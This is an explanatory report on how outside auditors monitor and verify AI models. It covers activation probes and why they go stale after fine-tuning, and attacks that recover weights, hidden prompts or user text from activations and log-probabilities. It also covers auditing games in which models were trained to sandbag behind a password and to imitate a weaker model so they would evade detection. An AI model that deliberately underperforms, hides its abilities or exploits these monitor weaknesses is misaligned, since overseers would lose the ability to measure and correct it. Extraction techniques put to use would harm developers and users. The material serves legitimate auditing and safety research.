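Having a place in the serving system matters only if the monitor has to act before the user sees the reply. The travel company could hold back its assistant's replies until a text reader had checked them, because the text passes through the company's own software. Only whoever runs the model can hold back replies until a probe has checked them.

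### Replaying a saved conversation

In a replay, the model can process the whole log in a single pass because the log already contains the tokens it originally sampled. Each token's activations depend only on the weights, the token itself and the tokens before it, so the same weights and tokens should produce the same activations, apart from rounding differences.

Monitors that Oldfield and colleagues trained on replays did about as well as those trained on live caches, so a later check needs only complete logs and the same checkpoint. An investigator could replay the log to find out why an assistant recommended a fraudulent product last month. Blocking a reply requires live access, because by the time the log is complete, the user has read the reply or the agent has run the command.

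A replay reproduces the model's activations only if the log contains every token the model processed. Oldfield and colleagues' logs did, because the researchers switched reasoning off. A reasoning model may produce thousands of hidden tokens before it replies, and the reply's activations depend on all of them. A customer who replayed only the visible conversation would get the activations of a model that had answered without reasoning. The log should also store tokens, not just text. If the model wrote "refundable" as "refund" and "able", but the replay software reads the saved word as one token, the activations will differ.

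Developers also retire models, and nobody can replay a retired model's conversations unless someone has kept a copy of its checkpoint. The copy has to include any adapter that was in use and store the weights in the numerical format the server used.

Rounding causes smaller differences. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the result. With three significant digits, adding 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right gives 100, because each 0.4 is rounded away, but adding the two small numbers first gives 101. The order depends on the hardware, the software and the number of requests the server processes together. Oldfield and colleagues processed one conversation at a time, so their result doesn't cover commercial servers, which process conversations in batches of varying size.

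Reading an activation can slightly change the model's output. Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference*, inserted observation points into Qwen3-0.6B. Most left the output identical to the last bit, but those on the queries and keys changed it in 16-bit arithmetic, because the server had to write out numbers that it would otherwise have passed directly to the next step. These differences should matter only for conversations that score close to a monitor's threshold, but in a dispute over one of those, the developer and the auditor could get different answers even if neither made a mistake.

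### Why monitors go out of date

Developers often change a model after release. They may quantise it, storing its numbers with fewer bits to make it cheaper to run, or fine-tune it for a new purpose. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) tested how an unchanged probe performs after the model is updated.

Duan trained linear probes on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, and requests that the model should refuse. Each probe read the activations at the prompt's last token in one of six layers. Duan then updated the models in up to 12 ways and tested the same probes on the new activations, for a total of 2,520 combinations of model, probe and update.

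| Update | Median change in AUROC | Probes that lost at least 0.05 | Probes that fell below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation to 8 or 4 bits | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Quantisation of weights only, by two other methods | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantisation of weights and activations | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| Fine-tuning with a LoRA adapter | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| The same adapter merged into the weights | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
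| Fine-tuning a quantised model (QLoRA) | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Quantisation did little damage to the probes, but every kind of fine-tuning made about half of them noticeably worse and about one in seven unusable. Merging the adapter into the weights had almost the same effect as keeping it separate, so the damage came from the change to the model, not from how the server applied it.

The losses also varied with what the probe detected. Across all the updates, 57% of probes for personal information lost at least 0.05, compared with 36% for harmful requests, 21% for high-stakes situations and 8% for requests to refuse. Probes for personal information probably did worst partly because two of the seven fine-tuning conditions changed how the model handles such information.

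AUROC understates how much worse the probes perform at a realistic threshold. The probes for harmful requests lost a median of only 0.024 in AUROC, but at a false positive rate of 1% their detection rate fell by a median of 10 percentage points.

The information that the probes need usually survives the update. When Duan trained new probes on the updated activations, the new probes typically recovered 98% of the lost performance. Suppose a model has two activations, and a probe with weights (1, 0) reads only the first. Harmful requests produce (3, 1) and harmless ones produce (−3, 1), so the probe separates them. If fine-tuning rotates these into (1, −3) and (1, 3), the probe gives both a score of 1, although the second activation still separates them.

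The repair that Duan tested reverses this kind of shift. It runs the same unlabelled texts through the old and new versions of the model, then fits a map A that converts the new activations h into approximations of the old ones. The unchanged probe then takes A·h as input instead of h. Of the 216 combinations Duan tried, 105 needed no repair, and the map repaired the other 111. The criterion was lenient, counting a probe as repaired if it regained half of its lost AUROC or rose above 0.70. But the results for personal information were much better than the criterion required, with AUROC returning to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 originally.

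The repair needs activations from both versions, so a developer could run it routinely after each update, but an auditor who built a probe during a single visit could not. The auditor also couldn't tell that the probe needed repair, because an outdated probe still produces plausible scores. The probe may even be out of date on the day of release because, as Charnock and colleagues point out, a model can change significantly while outsiders are still testing a pre-release version. One-off access can support a finding about one checkpoint, but outsiders who rely on a monitor need access after every update.

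Duan also trained a predictor to rank probes by how likely they are to fail, which would help a developer decide which to test first. The predictor uses only information available before anyone tests the probes on the updated model.

Duan tested only two small models, and none of the updates was as large as a move to a new model generation, for which a developer would expect to train new probes anyway. Real monitors may also be more fragile than the table suggests, because in a smaller check, probes that read the model's response lost 0.082 in AUROC, compared with 0.030 for probes that read the prompt. Monitors that read text largely avoid the problem, because a sentence means the same thing whichever checkpoint wrote it.

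### Moving activations off the server

A probe on the developer's own server can read an activation and discard it. An outsider who wants to study activations elsewhere needs someone to copy and store them, and there are a lot of them. Llama-3.3-70B has 80 layers with 8,192 activations each, and a 16-bit number takes up two bytes:

80 × 8,192 × 2 bytes ≈ 1.3 megabytes per token

The token fits in four bytes, so its activations take up about 330,000 times as much space. The next table extends the estimate to a service with a million conversations a day, each 1,000 tokens long.

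| What the server saves | Per token | Per conversation | Per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| The token | 4 bytes | 4 kilobytes | 4 gigabytes |
| One probe score | 2 bytes | 2 kilobytes | 2 gigabytes |
| Activations from one layer | 16 kilobytes | 16 megabytes | 16 terabytes |
| Activations from all 80 layers | 1.3 megabytes | 1.3 gigabytes | 1.3 petabytes |

This total covers only one list of numbers per layer. Saving the queries, keys, values and other intermediate results would multiply it several times. Developers have little reason to store all of this for ordinary traffic when they could keep the tokens and rerun the model on the few conversations that matter.

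Copying the activations can also slow the model down, because the standard tools often pause it while each copy leaves the graphics processor. Yu and colleagues found that PyTorch's built-in hooks, a common research tool, added 34% to 60% overhead to processing a batch of requests when they read seven values per layer. A plug-in for vLLM made users wait 10 to 15 times as long for the first token, even at one request per second.

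Yu and colleagues wrote software that avoids most of this delay. It copies the activations into a reserved area of the graphics processor's memory, and a separate process moves them to the main computer while the model keeps running. This added 0.4% to 6.8% overhead in batch processing and about 6% in moderate live use.

Their software still can't move data faster than the connection between the graphics processor and the computer allows. In a test that only processed prompts, which produces activations fastest, a small set of observation points added 13% to 32% overhead. Using all 325 points, including the full attention patterns, added 575% to 726%. A larger buffer only postponed the slowdown. Skipping some requests cut the overhead from 692% to 56%, but would leave gaps in an auditor's record.

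The engineering objection to exporting all of a model's activations is strong, but it is weak for exporting one layer from a sample of conversations. It hardly applies to probes that run where the activations already are.

### Recovering the model's parameters

The strongest reason for developers to refuse any arrangement that sends weights to an auditor is that the auditor would then have the model, and someone could steal it. A thief could run the model without the developer's monitors, remove its safety training or sell it, and the developer couldn't take it back.

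Activations can also reveal weights. Much of a model consists of steps that multiply a list x by a table of weights W to get a list y. Suppose an attacker can see x and y for a step with two inputs and two outputs. If the input (1, 0) gives (2, 5), the first column of W is (2, 5). If (0, 1) gives (3, 1), the second column is (3, 1), and the attacker has all four weights. Any two inputs work if neither is a multiple of the other. For a step with 8,192 inputs, an attacker needs 8,192 suitable pairs of input and output lists, which a few long documents could supply.

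In *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) carried out a harder version of this attack on a kind of encrypted computation in which the customer's computer does part of the work and therefore sees activations. To protect the weights, the server shuffles each list of activations into a new order before sending it. The researchers obtained lists with almost the same values and matched each number to the closest number in another list. If one list contains 0.31, −1.20 and 2.05 and the next contains 2.06, 0.30 and −1.21, the matching is obvious. They then solved for the weights. The recovered weight tables have their rows and columns in a different order, but they do the same calculation.

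The attack cost about a dollar in queries. It worked on Pythia-70m and GPT-2, which are tiny by current standards, and the attacker could choose inputs freely and see the activations at every multiplication. A probe usually needs one list of activations per token from a single layer. That list doesn't give an attacker both the input and the output of any single multiplication, so the attack doesn't carry over directly. Developers have good reason to refuse outsiders unlimited activations from every layer, but this experiment is weak evidence against sharing a sample of activations from one layer.

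Outsiders can also recover some of a model's parameters from log-probabilities. A model's last step multiplies a list of perhaps 8,192 activations by a table to produce a score for each of perhaps 100,000 tokens. Every list of scores is therefore a combination of the same 8,192 underlying lists. An outsider who collects enough scores can count the underlying lists, which gives the number of activations per layer, and can then use further algebra to recover the table itself, up to a change of coordinates. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) describes such an attack on commercial APIs, including those that return log-probabilities for only a few top tokens. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) shows how to recover further parameters of the output layer. Both methods recover only the end of the model, but they need less access than an activation monitor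 does.

Keeping the activations on the developer's servers and releasing only probe scores removes most of the risk, but some remains if outsiders can submit any probe they like. A probe with a weight of 1 on the first activation and 0 on all the others outputs the first activation, so outsiders could copy the complete list with 8,192 such probes, one for each activation. The developer could prevent this by limiting the number of probes or reviewing them first.

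### Reconstructing what users wrote

A developer can't protect users by deleting their text and sharing only the activations, because the activations usually determine the text.

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that, for models like these with randomly chosen initial weights and ordinary training, any two different prompts have zero probability of producing the same activations at the last token. The proof assumes that the model is a smooth function of its weights, so prompts can collide only for exceptional combinations of weights. Quantisation breaks this assumption, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover many commercial models. The researchers also made billions of comparisons in six real models and found no collisions.

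Their algorithm, SIPIT, recovers the text one token at a time from one layer's activations. If an attacker has the activations for "Is my deposit refundable?", they can run the model on each possible first token until the result matches the activations leaked for the first token, which identifies "Is". They then try each possible token after "Is", and repeat this for the rest of the question. With six tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000, this takes at most 600,000 attempts, compared with 10^30 for trying every possible six-token question.

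The attacker needs the model to make these comparisons, so an outsider who has only the activations can't use SIPIT. In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) use a different search that also needs the model. It gradually adjusts an artificial input until its activations approach the leaked ones, and only then chooses a token. They conclude that GPT-2's last-layer activations are as sensitive as the original text.

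Other attacks work without the weights. An attacker who can obtain activations for known texts can train a second model to translate activations back into text, as Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues did with activations from a middle layer. The survey *Model Inversion Attacks* (2024) describes a similar attack on models that several parties train together over a network. The attacker trains a model on public text paired with its activations, then uses it to reconstruct private training text from the activations the parties exchange.

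Log-probabilities, like activations, can expose a developer's hidden system message or a customer's instructions. *Language Model Inversion* (2023) reports that an attacker can often recover a hidden prompt from the model's probabilities for the next token. It also describes how to estimate enough of those probabilities from text output alone to reconstruct the prompt.

The privacy objection is valid when activations from real conversations leave the developer's servers, and developers and auditors should protect those activations as carefully as transcripts. The objection is much weaker for an auditor's own test questions, since the auditor already knows what they say and could learn at most the hidden instructions around them. It is also weak when an auditor investigating a flagged conversation has permission to read it.

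Reading activations on the developer's servers reduces the privacy risk only if the results don't contain the text in another form. A verbaliser's description can reveal a great deal by repeating what the user was asking about, while a probe score for a whole conversation reveals very little.

Privacy is a weaker reason to withhold the weights. They don't contain the conversations users are having with the deployed model, although the model may reproduce passages from its training data, which can include earlier conversations.

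### Trade secrets and staff time

Activations contain commercially useful information even if nobody can recover the weights from them. The number of activations reveals the model's dimensions, and a competitor could use their values to train a cheaper imitation. Yu and colleagues tested this kind of training on smaller versions of Qwen3-8B. They trained some to match its outputs on a set of commonsense questions, and others to match its activations as well. The second group scored 2 to 3 percentage points higher. However, Yu and colleagues built the small models from copied layers of the original, which a competitor without the weights couldn't do, so a competitor might benefit less.

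Charnock and colleagues mention other trade secrets that are outside the model, such as how a company selects its training data and the software that turns a model into an agent. An auditor can run a probe without knowing either. But evaluators who work for several developers might unintentionally pass on techniques, and those who test a company's safeguards learn where the safeguards fail, which would help an attacker if it leaked. Keeping every activation on the developer's servers doesn't remove these risks, because auditors remember what they learned. Confidentiality agreements and limits on who sees what can reduce these risks, as they do for auditors in other industries.

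Staff time is the only objection that applies more to giving auditors access on the developer's servers than to handing over the weights. An auditor with a copy of the weights does most of the work, but if the model stays on the developer's servers, the developer has to create accounts, provide computing power, supervise the sessions and fix whatever breaks. According to Charnock and colleagues, some companies may have no staff with experience of such arrangements, and experienced staff may not have time. Longer evaluations need more supervision and can delay a release.

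Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI have already done part of this work, since their own classifiers read activations in production. The additional work for them is letting an outsider use those systems safely. Charnock and colleagues expect standard terms and a dedicated contact person to reduce the effort, and note that companies already accept outside assessments that no law requires.

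## How much access an outside auditor needs

Every kind of access has some drawback for the developer, so it matters which kinds an audit can do without. Two papers from 2024 take positions on this that are closer than they sound. Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit, while Cen and Alur, in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that it is the only kind every audit requires. Later experiments test parts of both positions.

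### The limits of asking questions

An auditor with black-box access sees only how the model responds to the inputs they try. Suppose the travel company's assistant invents a refund policy in one conversation out of 100,000. An auditor who runs 3,000 test conversations has about a 3% chance of seeing it happen, so finding no invented policies is only weak evidence that the assistant never invents them.

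According to Casper and colleagues, auditors can search for faults far more efficiently if they have the model's weights. With the weights, they can compute gradients, which show how a small change to each part of the input would raise or lower the chance of a harmful reply, and then change the input in the way that raises that chance most. Without the weights, they have to estimate the gradients from many slightly different queries. Several of the most effective attacks on the closed models GPT-4 and Claude 2 began as gradient attacks on an open-weight model.

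An auditor could in principle use a model's activations to show that a fault is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of testing whether a model tailors its answers to a user's politics. If no classifier could tell from the activations whether the user had claimed to be liberal or conservative, the model could hardly be adjusting its answers to that claim. But an auditor will rarely get such a clear result. A capable model that has just read "I'm a conservative" will almost certainly represent that fact somewhere in its activations, and finding it there doesn't show that the model uses it.

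Fine-tuning can reveal abilities that safety training has only suppressed. A small number of harmful examples is often enough to restore them, which matters if the weights might leak or if the developer sells fine-tuning to customers.

An auditor needs documents or code to answer some questions. Queries alone don't show whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter in front of it, or which data caused a bias. A developer who knows the test questions can also train the model to pass the test without fixing the underlying fault.

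### The case for starting with queries

Cen and Alur compare four things an auditor might receive: the training data, the training procedure, the model's architecture without its weights, and the trained model. Models with the same data, procedure or architecture can behave very differently, so an auditor can't determine how the released model behaves from any of the first three.

Details of the training procedure can provide clues about how a system behaves. Around 2017, Facebook's news feed algorithm gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes. Its data scientists later found that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. Cen and Alur suggest that an audit of the training procedure might have made Facebook justify or drop the weighting earlier. But an auditor still has to test the released system to know what it does.

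Black-box access is the least intrusive way to audit a model because the developer reveals little about how the model works. The auditor can also try situations that haven't yet arisen, and the same test works on different models, even if their architectures differ.

To decide when an auditor needs more, Cen and Alur treat an audit as a hypothesis test:

H₀: g(f) ≤ 0    H₁: g(f) > 0

Here f is the system and g(f) is the amount by which it breaks a rule. For example, if the rule allows selection rates for men and women to differ by at most 5 percentage points, g(f) is the difference between the rates minus 0.05. The auditor assumes that the system complies (H₀) and rejects that assumption only on strong evidence.

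Suppose a hiring tool selects 30% of men and 20% of women. An auditor who accepts a 5% risk of wrongly flagging a compliant tool needs about 900 test applicants of each sex to have an 80% chance of flagging this one. With 100 of each, the chance is only about 20%.

Whether auditors presume compliance or a violation affects how much evidence a company will want to share. New York City's Local Law 144 requires yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools, and the city's rules call for statistically significant results without specifying which presumption applies. If auditors presume compliance, an employer gains by handing over as little data as possible. If they presumed a violation, data on 100 applicants of each sex would be too little to clear even a perfectly fair tool, because the margin of error would be about 10 percentage points, so the employer would have a reason to supply more.

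Specifying the test also shows what access the auditor needs. The New York law concerns selection rates, so Cen and Alur see no clear need for more than black-box access. They expect some other audits to need more, such as those that check whether a developer has removed someone's data from a model.

### What the two papers still dispute

Cen and Alur agree that black-box access isn't always sufficient. An auditor can't use it to determine a developer's intentions or whether the developer followed good practice. They also cite Casper and colleagues on the value of internal access for correcting faults. Casper and colleagues still treat queries as useful.

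The dispute is mostly over who has to justify further access. Cen and Alur would start with query access and add whatever a specified test requires, because auditors can't tailor a scalable procedure to every system. Casper and colleagues would grant more access whenever the public wants more scrutiny. This second approach suits a search for faults that nobody has thought of, since a hypothesis test needs someone to specify what it checks for.

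Researchers also differ over how far to trust a model's replies. Human recruiters can misreport their preferences during an audit, but Cen and Alur write that an AI system's answers are guaranteed to reflect how it would behave in practice. That is true only if the developer gives the auditor the deployed system and the system behaves the same way under test. Cen and Alur also list manipulation as an unsolved problem, and Anthropic found signs that Claude Opus 4.6 can be aware of a test without saying so, which is a reason to doubt that a system will behave the same way when tested.

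### Trading access against data

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) built simulated auditors and varied three resources: access to the model's internals, the number of queries or transcripts, and the size of the auditor's probe (a small neural network), which stands in for computing power. If two combinations of resources produce equally good audits, an auditor can trade one resource for another.

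At the lowest level of access, the auditor sees only the model's answer. The next level adds the raw score or log-probabilities, and the one after that adds activations from the hidden layer nearest the output. Each further level adds a layer closer to the input.

The order in which the auditor receives the layers affects the results. The gain from a layer received late reflects only the information that earlier layers didn't supply, so a small gain from a middle layer doesn't mean that it would be of little use on its own.

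The first task is to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a classifier's average predictions for two groups. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers with five inputs each, and gave the auditor between 4 and 100 queries per estimate. With a reasonably large probe, more queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, on a scale where the largest possible gap is 1. A larger probe reduced the error by 0.02 to 0.10, and more access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

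The gap in selection rates between groups is a property of the model's outputs, so an auditor mainly needs enough outputs to estimate it. When selection rates are near one half, an auditor who counts the outcomes of 50 queries per group will misestimate the gap by about 8 percentage points on average. With 5,000 queries per group, the average error falls below 1 point.

**Manipulated responses.** In the second task, the developer sometimes cheats by returning the classifier's response to a different input from the one the auditor sent. The substitute response flips the prediction but has similar confidence. Across 1,500 small classifiers, an auditor who saw only predictions had an AUROC of about 0.50, regardless of the number of queries or probe size.

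The improvement depended on what the auditor could access. Access to the raw score raised the AUROC by 0.08 on average, the hidden layer nearest the output by 0.06, the layer nearest the input by 0.05, and the middle layer by almost nothing. The layer nearest the input probably retains information about the input that later layers have lost. Even with these gains, the average AUROC was only about 0.69, partly because it includes auditors with a single query per classifier, who did little better than guess. More queries helped up to about 100 per classifier.

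The access an auditor needs also depends on how carefully the developer cheats. In a simpler version, the developer returned the response to the nearest input with the opposite prediction. Such inputs usually have raw scores close to zero, so an auditor could detect the cheating almost perfectly from the raw score alone. Neither version includes a developer who fabricates the activations.

The third task was to detect lies by four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters, from the Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. A system prompt told the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive, and a user then asked whether a statement was true. In one lie, Llama claimed that Bishkek, the capital of Kyrgyzstan, was a type of cuisine. The auditor saw the question and the reply but not the system prompt. The table gives the AUROC for the largest probe, averaged over the four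 models.

| Access | 100 transcripts | 560 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply text | 0.698 | 0.806 | 0.863 |
| Text and log-probabilities | 0.727 | 0.847 | 0.904 |
| The same, plus one hidden layer | 0.924 | 0.965 | 0.981 |
| The same, plus six hidden layers | 0.941 | 0.981 | 0.993 |

The auditor scored 0.904 with log-probabilities and 3,000 transcripts, but 0.924 with one hidden layer and only 100 transcripts, so 30 times as much data didn't make up for the missing layer. Once the auditor had one layer, more data could more easily make up for having fewer layers. It scored 0.981 with either one layer and 3,000 transcripts or six layers and 560.

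The models in this average differ greatly. For Qwen, one hidden layer with 100 transcripts scored 0.983, far above the 0.884 from log-probabilities with 3,000. For Mistral, log-probabilities with 1,000 transcripts scored 0.856, slightly above the 0.849 from one layer with 100. An access requirement based on one of these models could be wrong for the other.

The auditor needed little data from each layer. Goyal and colleagues averaged the activations over the reply and compressed them to 256 numbers, about half a kilobyte per reply. A full layer of Llama's activations takes 16 kilobytes per token. An auditor who accepts such a summary mostly avoids the problem of moving activations off the server.

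However, the experiment probably overstates what activations add, because the text-only auditor's probe receives only a compressed count of the tokens, without their order, and has no information about what Bishkek is. A capable language model would probably detect that lie from the text alone. When Parrack and colleagues added probe scores to a monitor that could interpret the text, the improvement was weak.

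### Lies of an unfamiliar kind

Goyal and colleagues took probes trained on only one kind of lie and tested them, without retraining, on three others. In the first, a user states a harmful purpose and asks a multiple-choice question, and the model picks a different letter than it usually does. In the second, the model denies knowing an answer it knows. In the third, it misdescribes its own character. With full access and the most data, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 on the kind of lie used in training to 0.67 on the others.

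More access sometimes lowered the AUROC. For the changed letters, Llama's AUROC was 0.41 with the reply text, 0.57 with log-probabilities and 0.49 with every hidden layer. The pattern was the same for Mistral. But when Qwen denied knowing an answer, full access raised the AUROC from 0.63 to 0.87.

More data didn't reliably help either. With all the hidden layers, the average score on unfamiliar lies rose from 0.695 with 100 transcripts to 0.701 with 300, then fell to 0.668 with 3,000. Using a probe with 25 times as many parameters raised the score by an average of only 0.03.

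Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes partly learned to detect the instruction to lie. The auditor never saw the system prompt, but the model had processed it, so the instruction could have affected the activations. Llama's results fit this explanation, since its score fell least on lies about its own character, where the system prompt can also tell the model to lie. An auditor who tested such a probe only on familiar lies would see an AUROC of 0.99 and miss the problem.

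The results are a lower bound on what an auditor could achieve with given resources, since a better method might do more with them. The simulated auditors can't choose a query based on the previous reply, fine-tune the model or question the developer's staff, and no access level in the experiment includes weights or training data. The first two tasks use tiny models, so it's unclear how well their results apply to large ones.

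### Searching for a planted fault

In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a hidden fault, and another team investigates the model to find the fault. According to Goyal and colleagues, in an early game that Anthropic ran in 2025, a team with the weights and training data uncovered a model's hidden objective, while a team with only API access did not. Dietz and colleagues later tested their reviewer persona on a replica of this model.

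The outcome supports Casper and colleagues, but it doesn't show that the successful team needed to read activations, because that team also had the training data. If the original model, like the replica, learned its biases from documents that described them, someone could have found those descriptions by searching the data.

*AuditBench* (2026) offers a more controlled comparison. It contains 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, and an investigator agent that questions a model over several turns before naming the behaviour. The researchers gave the agent different tools to see how much each one helped:

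- Black-box tools change how the agent prompts the model. With prefilling, for example, the agent writes the first words of the model's reply and lets the model continue.
- Scaffolded black-box tools add a second model that invents varied inputs for these techniques.
- White-box tools read or change activations. They include sparse autoencoders and steering vectors, which push the activations in a chosen direction.

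The agent succeeded most often with the scaffolded black-box tools, possibly because they produce ordinary text, which a language model can interpret more easily than a list of internal features. Anthropic's automated auditor also did best with natural language autoencoders, which give their results in words. A human specialist might get more out of the white-box tools than the agent did. An ordinary customer might not be able to use all the black-box tools, since prefilling needs an interface that accepts a partly written reply.

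The research organisation FAR.AI argues that some faults leave no evidence in the outputs. In *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026), its Deception Team describes a model that always uses the word "incidentally" when it answers physics questions, and convincingly denies doing so. The example shows that questioning a model can fail to reveal a fault, but an auditor who compared a few dozen physics answers with answers on other subjects would probably notice the word. The argument is stronger for a goal that affects a model's behaviour only in situations the auditor can't anticipate or reproduce.

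### The sandbagging games

A model sandbags when it conceals how capable it is, for example by failing a test of dangerous knowledge that it could pass. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes games organised by the UK AI Security Institute with researchers from FAR.AI and Anthropic. In each game, a red team prepared five models, two of which it had trained to underperform on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. A blue team had to distinguish these two sandbaggers from the other three models, which were harmless.

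| Stage | What the blue team could use | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial game, with simple models | Transcripts and prompting | 40 person-hours | Missed one sandbagger |
| Final game, first phase | Transcripts, prompting and activations | 160 person-hours | 1 of 5 models classified correctly |
| Final game, second phase | Training as well | 80 person-hours | 2 of 5 models classified correctly |

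In the final game, flagging every model would also have given two correct answers out of five. The blue team had relied too heavily on transcripts and prompting in the first phase, and flagged all three harmless models. The red team had made some models look suspicious by giving them odd habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives. It had also trained the sandbaggers to imitate a weaker model's real answers and log-probabilities, so their poor results looked genuine.

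Linear probes did better than the black-box methods, indicating deception in one of the sandbaggers across many tests. But the double negatives also triggered the probes, and the blue team had trouble calibrating them and deciding whether to trust them. FAR.AI's Deception Team rightly cites this game as a failure of black-box methods, but the blue team had access to activations in the same phase and still lost.

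Fine-tuning was the most useful kind of access. Training on a single correct answer from the test restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. Training on other tests didn't work, and neither did training the models not to refuse.

Training a model on correct answers can help an auditor measure what it can do, but a higher score afterwards doesn't prove that the model was sandbagging, or hiding its ability, because the same training sometimes improved the harmless models too. An auditor who only wants to know whether a model is dangerous doesn't need that proof, but does need correct answers to train on, which may be hard to obtain for the most dangerous subjects.

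Taylor and colleagues caution that ten models and one blue team are too few to give reliable detection rates. They directly trained models to underperform, as a dishonest developer might, and a model that began sandbagging on its own could be easier or harder to catch. Several white-box methods looked promising after the game, but by then the researchers knew which models were sandbagging.

### Matching access to the question

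The results suggest that an auditor should choose the question first and then ask for the access it needs.

| Audit question | Access to ask for |
|---|---|
| Do outcomes differ between groups? | Black-box access with enough queries |
| Does the model ever produce a certain kind of harmful reply? | Black-box access can prove that it does; weights and fine-tuning make a negative finding more credible |
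| How capable is the model at its best? | Fine-tuning, with correct answers to train on |
| Does the model have an unknown hidden behaviour? | Black-box access with automated prompting first, then training data and internals |
| Did the developer return the model's real response? | Log-probabilities, and activations if the developer may have cheated carefully |
| Is the model lying or sandbagging? | Activations may help, but no kind of access settles it yet |
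| What caused a fault, and did the developer act responsibly? | Documents, training data, code and staff |
| Is a claim about the model's internal states true? | Activations |

The second row explains why both 2024 papers can be right. A journalist who wants to show that a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice needs only the chatbot and a few saved replies. A regulator deciding whether a model is safe to release needs evidence that something won't happen, which is the kind of evidence black-box access is worst at providing.

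For some questions, an auditor can't tell in advance which level of access is enough. In Oldfield and colleagues' experiments, a monitor based on log-probabilities nearly matched the best monitor on forum posts but failed for one model on code reviews. An auditor could start with the more limited access and test how well it works on a few cases with known answers before asking for more.

An auditor may be able to check a developer's claim about its own monitor without access to the model's weights or activations. For example, to check that a probe detects nine in ten attempts to extract weapons instructions, the auditor needs the probe's scores on attempts and harmless requests the auditor chooses, and some way to confirm that the scores came from the deployed probe and model.

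## How outsiders can run or verify internal checks

An outsider can run or verify a model's internal checks in several ways, which differ in what the auditor and developer exchange and in what the auditor must take on trust.

| Arrangement | Who holds the weights | What the auditor sends | What comes back | What the auditor takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | The auditor | Nothing | Anything the auditor computes | That a hosted service runs the same weights |
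| Remote interface | The developer or a host | Experiment code | Results, within limits | That the server ran the code on the right checkpoint |
| Secure room | The developer | Staff | Notes and approved results | That the machine in the room runs the deployed model |
| Protected hardware | The developer | Test code and questions | Signed results | The chip maker |
| Auditor's probe on the developer's server | The developer | A probe and unlabelled conversations | Scores | That the scores come from the agreed model |
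| Developer's own monitor | The developer | Planted test cases | Alerts and log samples | That the logs are complete |

Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four levels, by how much the auditor accepts on trust. An auditor can rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged the top two levels not yet feasible.

### Models with public weights

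An auditor who downloads an open-weight model can run every monitor described so far without anyone's permission, and other auditors can repeat the work. The main obstacle is hardware. The weights of Llama-3.3-70B take up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits each, more than an 80-gigabyte graphics processor can hold.

The findings apply to the downloaded version. A company that sells access to the same model may have quantised or fine-tuned it, or may be running a cheaper one. *CertClaim* (2026) describes how an outside auditor can test a provider's claim about what it is running. The provider lists every deployment it is authorised to use, and the auditor runs coding tasks through each. The auditor then gives the public service similar tasks, and rejects the claim only if no single deployment on the list explains all the results.

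For open-weight models, the auditor can also generate replies locally and see where the service's reply ranks among them. If the service runs the same model, its reply is equally likely to have any rank. With 99 local replies, it should rank in the top five about 5% of the time. If it does so in half of the tests, the service is probably running a different model.

### Running the auditor's code on the developer's servers

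Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, use the term "de facto white-box" for access that lets an evaluator run any process on a model without copying its weights. Researchers already work this way with open-weight models. *NNsight and NDIF* (2024) describes software that records an experiment as a graph of operations, such as reading layer 31, multiplying by a list of weights and returning the total. It sends the graph to a server where the model is split across several graphics processors. Each runs the steps that involve its share of the model's weights, and the researcher downloads the combined result.

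The developer of a closed model could offer the same service, but it would have to limit which operations auditors can run and how large the results can be. Otherwise, an auditor's code could copy the activations. Charnock and colleagues suggest temporary accounts that expire automatically, only the permissions the work requires, and a record of everything each auditor does. The weak point may be the auditor's own security. Tlaie and Farrell describe a scenario in which an evaluator carelessly leaves login details where others can find them.

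The auditor worries that the server may hold a different model. Tlaie and Farrell suggest comparing cryptographic hashes before the evaluation. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if anyone alters the file. But if the developer's own software reports the hash, a dishonest developer could report the expected hash while running a different model.

### Secure rooms and protected hardware

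Tlaie and Farrell prefer on-site evaluations to remote ones because the developer keeps full control over access and less can leak. Charnock and colleagues list precautions that other industries use, including personnel screening, escorts, document rooms and a ban on wireless connections for outside devices. If material is too sensitive for the whole audit team, Brundage and colleagues suggest showing it to a few auditors on site under a strict confidentiality agreement, or having an AI system summarise it.

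Tlaie and Farrell doubt that governments will soon make on-site inspections compulsory across borders. AI has no equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, and states may suspect foreign inspectors of spying. They recommend voluntary visits in the meantime.

Protected hardware lets the two sides combine their secrets without showing them to each other. A trusted execution environment is an isolated part of a computer whose contents the machine's operator can't read or change. In a procedure called remote attestation, the hardware computes a hash of a program when it loads, called a measurement, and signs the measurement with a protected key. An outsider then checks the signature and compares the measurement with the hash of the program they expected.

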